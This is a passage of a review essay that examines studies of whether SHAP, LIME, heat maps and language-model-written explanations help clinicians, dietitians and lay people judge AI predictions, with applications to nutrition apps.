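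The clinicians also wanted information that a standard SHAP chart leaves out. A nurse asked for normal ranges, and one cardiologist wanted to see how the values had changed over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. Another said that a risk of 83% meant little without context, but that a tenfold increase in risk would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

Normal ranges would be especially useful because SHAP's baseline is the average patient in the data, not a healthy person. On a ward where most patients eat poorly, a dietitian who sees that a patient's intake lowered his predicted risk might think he is eating enough, when he is only eating more than most of the other patients.

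Because the clinicians knew the inputs, they could find fault with the explanations. One cardiologist objected to a sodium level of 155 as "incompatible with life". That is an exaggeration, but 155 is far too high to be a sensible target. The same cardiologist worried that someone might see the predicted risk fall as hemoglobin rose and wrongly decide to give a transfusion. Both objections were to the counterfactual examples, not SHAP, but they show the kind of checking that supporters of attributions have in mind. An oncologist looking at a list of organ measurements would find it much harder to make such objections.

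The interviews could not show whether SHAP helps clinicians recognize a wrong prediction, because the participants never had to decide whether to reject one. Two senior cardiologists had checked beforehand that the patient's case and the explanations were plausible. Ten participants said that the SHAP chart fitted their clinical experience, and 11 commented positively on its value for deciding when to trust the model.

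### Ten doctors and 50 wrong predictions

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, did show clinicians predictions that were wrong. Five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors from a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed the cases of ten real patients with COVID-19. A model had predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital or could recover at home. Most of its inputs were familiar to the doctors, such as age, breathing problems, blood tests and other illnesses, and it also used findings from a chest X-ray.

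Each doctor reviewed ten model predictions, five of which were wrong, and knew that some would be wrong. For every patient, the doctors saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, a separate model that people can read directly. They then said whether they agreed with the prediction.

The ten doctors agreed with the predictions 86% of the time on average, or in 86 of their 100 judgements. At most 50 of those agreements were with right predictions, so at least 36 were with wrong ones. The doctors therefore accepted wrong predictions at least 72% of the time, and they followed right predictions at most 28 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

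Some of this agreement may have been reasonable. Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what happened to the patient, but what happened to patients during the pandemic may have depended partly on how many beds were free. Comments from two doctors who thought aloud as they worked also suggest that the wrongly predicted patients were harder to classify, so many may have been borderline cases.

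The experiment also can't show that SHAP caused the agreement. The doctors did not record their own decision before they saw the prediction, and they gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have encouraged the doctors to trust the rest.

SHAP was the most popular explanation overall. The infectious disease specialists preferred it for 72% of their cases and the emergency doctors for 44%. The emergency doctors preferred the decision tree for another 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the flowcharts they carry in their heads. In a thesis about the same ten doctors, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, Orłowska (2024) reports that they found SHAP the least demanding.

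The two doctors who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each decision tree. Each agreed with nine of the ten predictions they saw, including at least four of the five that were wrong. One of them spent longer looking at the patient's data when the prediction was wrong, and may have sensed a problem.

The three doctors who said they were familiar with AI agreed with the predictions less often than the others did, between 70% and 80% of the time. Even so, each accepted at least two of the five wrong predictions they were shown. The two who were sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time.

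Unlike the oncologists in the cachexia interviews, these doctors understood the inputs and had watched a training video about the explanations. That evidently wasn't enough to make them reject most of the wrong predictions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a similar problem with heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a model. In one experiment, radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate overall but overruled the model's mistakes less often.

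### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

Nutrition teams also decide how to treat a patient, for example how much to feed and how quickly. A clinician can follow part of a treatment recommendation and reject the rest. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied this with 24 intensive-care clinicians and an AI for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

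The AI sorts patients into 750 groups according to their condition, then chooses one of 25 combinations of doses for each group. The clinicians made decisions about four patients taken from hospital records. They had no AI for the first patient. For the second, they saw a written recommendation, and for the third, they also saw a SHAP chart. For the last, they saw a chart that compared five possible treatments.

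On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the text alone, and 1.08 points higher for its effect on their confidence in their own choice. The SHAP chart always came after the plain text, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the system. With either display, they made the same choice as the AI only about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen its recommendation. With 24 decisions for each display, that is about ten matching decisions compared with eight.

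The average hides very different ways of using the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups based on what they said as they worked:

| Response to the AI | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | No apparent influence | Switched fully to the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiated | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Followed or rejected it as a whole | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
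| Always accepted some of it | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The clinicians who negotiated might accept the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or agree with a drug but first wait a couple of hours to see whether fluids worked. They were more open to surprising advice if the patient seemed stable. One otherwise willing clinician thought a recommended dose of fluid was too small, comparing it to "sprinkling water on her".

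A dietitian could easily treat feeding advice the same way. She might accept a model's target of 1,800 kilocalories a day but start at half that because the patient is at risk of refeeding syndrome. A study that recorded only whether she accepted the target would miss the more important decision to start low.

The SHAP chart also showed only why the AI had put a patient in a particular group, while the clinicians wanted to know why it recommended a certain treatment for that group. One clinician had assumed that the AI relied on the pressure in a central vein, and was surprised to see a change in blood urea nitrogen on the chart. Another could not see why low urea nitrogen should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Rejecting it may have been right, but the chart was a poor reason to do so, because the AI may have used urea nitrogen only to identify similar patients.

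A feeding model could cause the same confusion. If it grouped a patient with others at high risk of refeeding syndrome, a SHAP chart might show that low phosphate was the main reason, but it would not explain why the model then recommended 1,000 kilocalories instead of 1,500.

Eleven of the clinicians wanted to collect more information at the bedside. Some would have raised the patient's legs to see how her blood pressure responded, or used ultrasound, and one said this would settle a disagreement with the AI about fluids. Such tests are a better way to check the AI's advice than any explanation computed from its own data. A dietitian also has a better check when she can examine the patient for swelling.

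Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done, and there was no established right answer, so nobody knows which clinicians treated their patients best. Those who ignored the advice may have avoided mistakes or missed better treatments.

### What dietitians report about AI

None of these four studies included dietitians, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether SHAP or LIME changes a dietitian's decisions. Most studies of dietitians and AI are surveys or interviews about AI in general.

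Johnson, Hurt and colleagues (2026) surveyed dietitians at the Mayo Clinic, a large US healthcare system, for *Perceptions of Registered Dietitian Nutritionists (RDNs) on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 64 who responded, 91% agreed that clear explanations from AI were important and 81% were concerned about errors. Only 19% were confident in AI's accuracy, and 16% agreed that dietitians trust its recommendations. Still, 59% were comfortable using AI alongside their own clinical judgement. Just over a third of those invited took part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

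Toprak, Ercakir and Gobel (2026), in *Navigating the AI era in dietetics*, interviewed 16 dietitians in Türkiye. Many equated AI with ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell what kind of explanation the dietitians had in mind. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may want it to cite its sources, which is very different from a SHAP bar chart showing how much albumin and BMI contributed to a prediction.

*Dietitians' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (Güner, Yuca and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with another 29 dietitians in Türkiye. The dietitians valued AI for saving time on routine work but worried about privacy and the loss of human contact. One asked who would be responsible for a mistake: the dietitian, the developer or the AI system. The answer could affect dietitians' reliance on AI more than a SHAP chart does. A dietitian who expects to be blamed for a missed case may follow up every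 high score, however weak the reasons for it.

Many dietitians have little experience with AI to base their opinions on. *Development and Implementation of Novel Virtual Triage* includes a survey of eight dietitians in a service for irritable bowel syndrome. Seven thought that AI could complement their work, but none had used it.

Research on parenteral nutrition, which delivers nutrients into a vein, has come closer to testing actual decisions. HealthDay's *AI model can optimize, standardize total parenteral nutrition formulas* describes TPN2.0, a model that was trained on 79,790 prescriptions for 5,913 patients and recommends one of 15 standard formulas. In a blinded study of 192 newborns, physicians rated its recommendations above current best practice. Nutrition Insight's *Researchers want hospitals to use new AI nutrition prescriptions* reports that the raters were ten doctors who prescribe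 intravenous nutrition.

That is good evidence about the quality of the advice, but not about reliance, because doctors who don't know which prescription came from a model can't trust the model too much or too little. The study also did not test whether an attribution would help them reject a bad prescription.

The best evidence from dietitians' everyday work comes from Mount Sinai, where they can see the top factors behind each patient's malnutrition score. Besculides and colleagues found that all the dietitians they interviewed knew about this list, though not all used it. Many checked it when they doubted a score, and it often helped them understand an unexpectedly extreme one. Using the list this way is efficient, but it depends on the dietitian noticing that a score looks odd.

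These dietitians also knew many of the ways the score could go wrong. They had seen false alarms in patients with low albumin or excess fluid, with anemia after bleeding, and with low platelets because of a transplant. They knew that BMI means little after an amputation. Some had had to correct doctors who believed that low albumin always means malnutrition. A dietitian who sees low platelets at the top of the list for a transplant patient can discount them immediately, whereas most of the oncologists in the cachexia interviews could not have challenged the organ measurements in this way.

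Even so, some of the dietitians mistakenly thought that the list always contained the same factors in a different order. They also asked whether albumin, platelets and hemoglobin carry the same weight in the model, which has 53 inputs according to Liou and colleagues. A SHAP chart would at least show how much each one contributed to a particular patient's score.

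## Do patients and other lay users respond differently from clinicians?

The Mount Sinai dietitians could discount some scores because they knew how a transplant affects platelets. A patient who sees the same list of factors usually doesn't know this. He may know things the dietitian doesn't, such as what he ate last night, but he has less medical knowledge for judging the explanations, so they might mislead him more often.

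### Doctors and the public diagnosing skin conditions

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether lay users respond differently from clinicians, using 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The study did not involve nutrition, SHAP or LIME.

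Each lay person decided whether 12 photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some saw nothing else. The rest also saw a heat map of the areas that had contributed to the answer, three similar images, or a written explanation. The researchers produced the written explanations by giving GPT-4V, a separate language model, the AI's answer, right or wrong, and asking it to explain it.

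The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points. On their own, they were right about 70% of the time.

| | Prediction alone | Heat map | Similar images | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

None of the explanations seems to have made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Because there were only two possible answers, the accuracy figures also show how often people agreed with the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, written text raised agreement with right answers by 4.8 points and with wrong answers by 6.5. For similar images the increases were 2.3 and 2.4 points, and for heat maps 0.9 and 0.7. All three raised overall accuracy, written text the most, because the AI was right five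 times out of six.

Xu and colleagues found that the text explanations rarely included made-up signs of disease but often relied on ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the text mentioned that the mole's two halves didn't match. When the AI was right, the advantage of text over heat maps and similar images was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. This suggests that lay people were not responding mainly to the medical content, much like the people who trusted empty explanations in the nutrition app.

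Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that text explanations often made lay people more confident in wrong answers. The 2025 version of the paper found that when the AI was wrong, people's confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy if they had read the explanations.

The physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and written text by 17.7, with the other two displays in between. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. They did on average, but there were only about 38 physicians per display and the difference could easily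 be due to chance (p = 0.27).

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they were resilient to its errors. But their accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. Suppose a physician looks at a Lyme disease rash and writes "eczema", then changes her answer to "ringworm" because the AI suggests it. The AI has misled her, but both answers are wrong, so her accuracy stays the same.

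The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison group than lay people. They called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This fits the idea that experience protects people from deferring to the AI, but students who ignored the AI could also have missed the cases it got wrong because they lacked knowledge.

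The evidence that written explanations make lay people more compliant is stronger than the evidence that doctors can resist bad advice, since the ten doctors in Pavia accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw. Written explanations may still help doctors judge their own accuracy. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI.

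Half of the participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer. Among physicians who got written text, seeing it first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points, but with about 19 physicians in each group, that is only three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That advice is reasonable, but this result only weakly supports it.

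### What carries over from moles to meals

The heat maps in this study are feature attributions for images, shown as colours instead of bars. A coloured patch at the edge of a mole shows which area influenced the model's prediction, but not whether the shape, the colour or a stray hair mattered. A SHAP chart for a meal can name its inputs, so a person who ate lentils can see the mistake if the chart lists 70 grams of rice.

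Lay people have knowledge about their own meals that participants in the skin study lacked about moles. They know the ingredients, how much they ate and how they felt after eating the same thing last week. Someone with a glucose monitor can also check a forecast against the result a couple of hours later, whereas participants in the skin study did not learn during the task whether they were right. The skin results may therefore overstate how readily a person with diabetes would accept a wrong forecast about a familiar breakfast.

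These results apply better to claims that people can't check, such as how much a new food will raise their blood sugar. A fluent paragraph about fibre and insulin could make a wrong forecast more convincing, just as the paragraphs about irregular borders did. Xu and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. An app that clearly displayed its uncertainty might do less harm.

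### A cancer-risk explanation as a chart and as text

Rago and colleagues compared lay people and medical students on the same task. Both groups saw explanations of QCancer's predictions but made no decisions about the patients. Everyone saw SHAP charts and results from Occlusion-1, which changes one input at a time. Half saw the Occlusion-1 results as charts and half as text.

One invented patient, Joyce Acorn, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a 31.9% predicted risk of stomach or gullet cancer. According to Occlusion-1, her predicted risk would be 30.8 percentage points lower without her difficulty swallowing, 22.1 points lower without her indigestion, and 17.7 points lower if she were a non-smoker.

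This is easier to put into words than a Shapley value, but it can still mislead. The six figures in her explanation add up to 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because removing any one of several findings would remove much of the same risk. She might also think treating her indigestion would make her safer. If an antacid stopped the symptom, the model would predict a lower risk, but any tumour would still be there.

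Members of the public rated their understanding at 6.6 out of 10 for the text and 5.6 for the SHAP charts. They also trusted the text more, rating it 5.4 compared with 4.8 for the SHAP charts. They found the Occlusion-1 charts no easier to understand than the SHAP charts.

The medical students also found the text easier to understand than the SHAP charts. Unlike the other group, they trusted only the Occlusion-1 charts significantly more than the SHAP charts, by about 0.6 points. Rago and colleagues did not test whether the two groups differed, and the students' results may just be noisier because there were fewer of them. If the difference is real, perhaps students who are used to reading charts don't find prose more trustworthy.

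Neither group did better than guessing when asked what a SHAP percentage meant. With Occlusion-1, only the students reliably did better than guessing. The researchers did not write a text version of SHAP because they doubted they could make one that was both faithful and understandable.

### Asking a language model to explain the chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from SHAP, LIME and other methods in seven decision scenarios, with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the written explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their stated trust by 0.26. People with the least previous experience of such charts gained the most.

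These results show that lay people like having someone explain the chart. But the main measures were ratings, and people could well have given the text for the moles good ratings too. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not objectively measure what people understood.

Language models can also misread the charts. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that sends SHAP values and charts to ChatGPT and returns a written explanation for a general reader or an expert. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual. In the earlier malnutrition example, this would mean telling a patient that his risk was 20% when the model had predicted 70%. To prevent this, Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of both terms to the instructions. A dietitian looking at the chart might notice such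 an error, but a patient who saw only the text could not.

Tessa, Cidjeu and colleagues (2026), in *A Lay User Explainable Food Recommendation System*, describe a recommender that uses rules from nutrition experts to exclude unsuitable recipes and match meals to a person's energy needs. They train two decision trees to imitate its choices, one using facts about the person and the other using facts about the recipe. SHAP ranks the inputs to each tree, and a language model turns the most important ones into a paragraph.

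Tessa and colleagues write that their approach "enhances user trust", but they did not test this. They asked 19 people to rate explanations written by four language models, and the two GPT models scored close to 4 out of 5. Nobody saw a recommendation without an explanation or with only a SHAP chart, and the survey did not ask people to decide whether to cook the meal. Tessa and colleagues consider their approach valid partly because every model averaged more than 2.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3.

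The instructions to the language model are a bigger problem because they amount to a request for a sales pitch. They begin with "Convince me that" and the recipe's name, followed by its attributes. One participant preferred an explanation because it "sold it better", while another rejected one that sounded like a commercial.

In the paper's worked example, the system recommends spaghetti carbonara to a vegetarian called Emna and explains that the dish suits her diet. Carbonara normally contains cured pork, and the example doesn't say that this version is meat-free. If it isn't, the explanation would wrongly reassure her that the dish is vegetarian. Tessa and colleagues warn in the same paper that engaging language can lead to too much trust and even manipulation.

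It is also unclear why this recommender needs SHAP. Its rules already contain the real reasons for excluding a recipe, and the app could display those. The decision trees only imitate the rules, so an explanation based on the trees could be wrong even when the rules are right.

### Explanations in a workplace canteen

*An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment* (De Croon, 2025) tested explanations with people choosing their own lunches. For seven weeks in early 2022, employees of a pharmaceutical company used an app that recommended meals from the company restaurant. Some orders were only simulated because of COVID-19 restrictions.

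A "why" button gave three reasons for each recommendation, which matched the three parts of the ranking. The ranking gave 65% of the weight to how well a meal met the person's nutritional needs, 25% to its similarity to meals they had ordered or liked, and 10% to its popularity among similar users. The nutritional part favoured meals that supplied what a person's diet lacked, so a high-fibre meal would rank higher for someone who ate little fibre. These explanations had the advantage of describing the actual formula, and did not use SHAP or LIME.

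Of 176 employees who expressed interest, 136 completed a diet questionnaire and ordered at least twice, but only 41 finished the study. Of these, 36 found the explanations clear and 32 understood why the app recommended its meals, but only 22 felt the recommendations matched their tastes. One participant who liked hot lunches complained of always getting salads, and another wrote that it was "unfortunate that I almost always got the same advice".

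Participants' diets changed slightly. De Croon appears to count the people for whom each food group was a leading source of a nutrient. By that measure, the number who relied on potatoes, rice and pasta for carbohydrate fell from six to three, and the number who relied on vegetables for protein rose from two to four. With so few people, ordinary variation in what they ate or remembered could explain these changes. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, and those who stayed for seven weeks were probably more interested in healthy eating than those who left. It therefore can't show that the explanations changed anyone's diet.

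It does suggest that people can understand a recommendation without wanting to follow it. A wider menu might have solved the problem for the person who wanted a hot lunch, but a better explanation would not have.

### What a patient needs to know

Suppose an app predicts that a man's blood sugar will rise by 4.2 mmol/L after his usual porridge, compared with an average of 2.5 for all users' breakfasts. A SHAP chart attributes 1.0 of the difference to carbohydrate, 0.5 to his high long-term blood sugar and 0.2 to a short night's sleep. He can't change the last two before breakfast. As in the earlier BMI example, the carbohydrate bar doesn't show what would happen if he ate half the porridge.

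He would get more use from a short list of alternatives, with a new prediction for each:

| Breakfast | Predicted rise (mmol/L) | Drawback for him |
|---|---|---|
| Full bowl of porridge | 4.2 | None |
| Half a bowl | 3.3 | He is hungry by ten |
| Half a bowl with plain yoghurt and nuts | 2.8 | It costs more |
| Omelette | 1.4 | He has no time to cook before an early shift |

The omelette looks best if blood sugar is all that matters, but he is more likely to keep eating the yoghurt and nuts. The app can calculate the middle column by running the model again, but he has to supply the information for the last column, and many apps may not collect everything that matters. De Croon's ranking, for instance, did not include price.

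The predictions in the table could also be wrong, but he can try the yoghurt for a few mornings and check his glucose monitor. That would test the prediction better than he could test any of the SHAP bars.

*Towards interactive explanation-based nutrition virtual coaching systems* (Buzcu, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) describes a nutrition coach that lets users object to a recipe or its explanation. They can say that they recently ate an ingredient, dislike it or are allergic to it. They can also reject the explanation, for example because it doesn't fit their case. The coach then revises the recipe, the explanation or both. Most participants valued being able to give feedback, and people agreed to a recipe more often and in fewer rounds with the interactive version than with a conventional one.

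Agreement is a poor measure of success for a nutrition coach, however. Buzcu and colleagues designed their coach to compromise by moving from the healthiest recipes towards ones the person would like, and a coach that recommended popular but unhealthy meals might reach agreement even faster. A fair test would also compare how healthy the accepted meals were and check whether people ate them.

Buzcu and colleagues describe some explanations that are closer to what a patient needs than a SHAP chart is. One type compares the recommended dish with a real alternative, such as a salad with much less fat. Another states what would have changed the recommendation, for example that without a seafood allergy, the person would have got a salmon salad. The allergy explanation gives a real reason, but the person can't act on it because they can't change the allergy. An app that looks for changes a person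 could make must be told which inputs that person can control.

A reason to act can also come from outside the model. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested explanations in a chronic pain app with 262 people. A chart showed which themes in a person's pain diary had led to a recommendation. A text added, for example, that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions. Health professionals supplied this link between the problem and the exercise, which feature attribution could not have done. People strongly preferred the chart and text together, although most of their ratings, including trust, did not differ. They always saw the combination second, which may have affected their preference.

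### A right to reasons

One could object that the discussion so far judges explanations by the wrong standard. A doctor who tells a patient to give up bread should say why, because the patient has to live with the restriction. This holds even if the patient would have complied anyway and the reason won't help him spot a mistake. On this view, respect for patients entitles them to the reasons behind an app's diet recommendations, even if a study finds that explanations don't improve accuracy.

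In the canteen study, for example, a woman could read that the salad would give her more fibre, understand this and still order the lasagne. If the salad is better for her, a researcher who measures reliance would record underreliance. Someone who cares about her autonomy would say the explanation had worked, because she knew what she was giving up. De Croon makes a related practical argument, based on the psychological theory that people are more likely to sustain a change when they feel they chose it. The canteen study was too short and lost too many participants to test whether explanations have this effect.

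Respect for users is a good reason to give explanations, but it also sets a demanding standard for them. A user who can't tell what the percentages mean hasn't received a useful reason, and most people in the cancer-risk study apparently couldn't tell. Using a language model to convince the user is even worse. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation because the text was persuasive has made a less informed choice than someone who saw only the prediction and a warning that it might be wrong.

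De Croon's app met much of this standard in a few sentences because its ranking formula was simple. Nobody can summarize a complex glucose model that briefly without leaving out much of how it works. But an app based on such a model could still show the man how his blood sugar responded to similar past breakfasts and how far off its previous forecasts were. He could understand both, and either might give him a good reason to ignore today's forecast.
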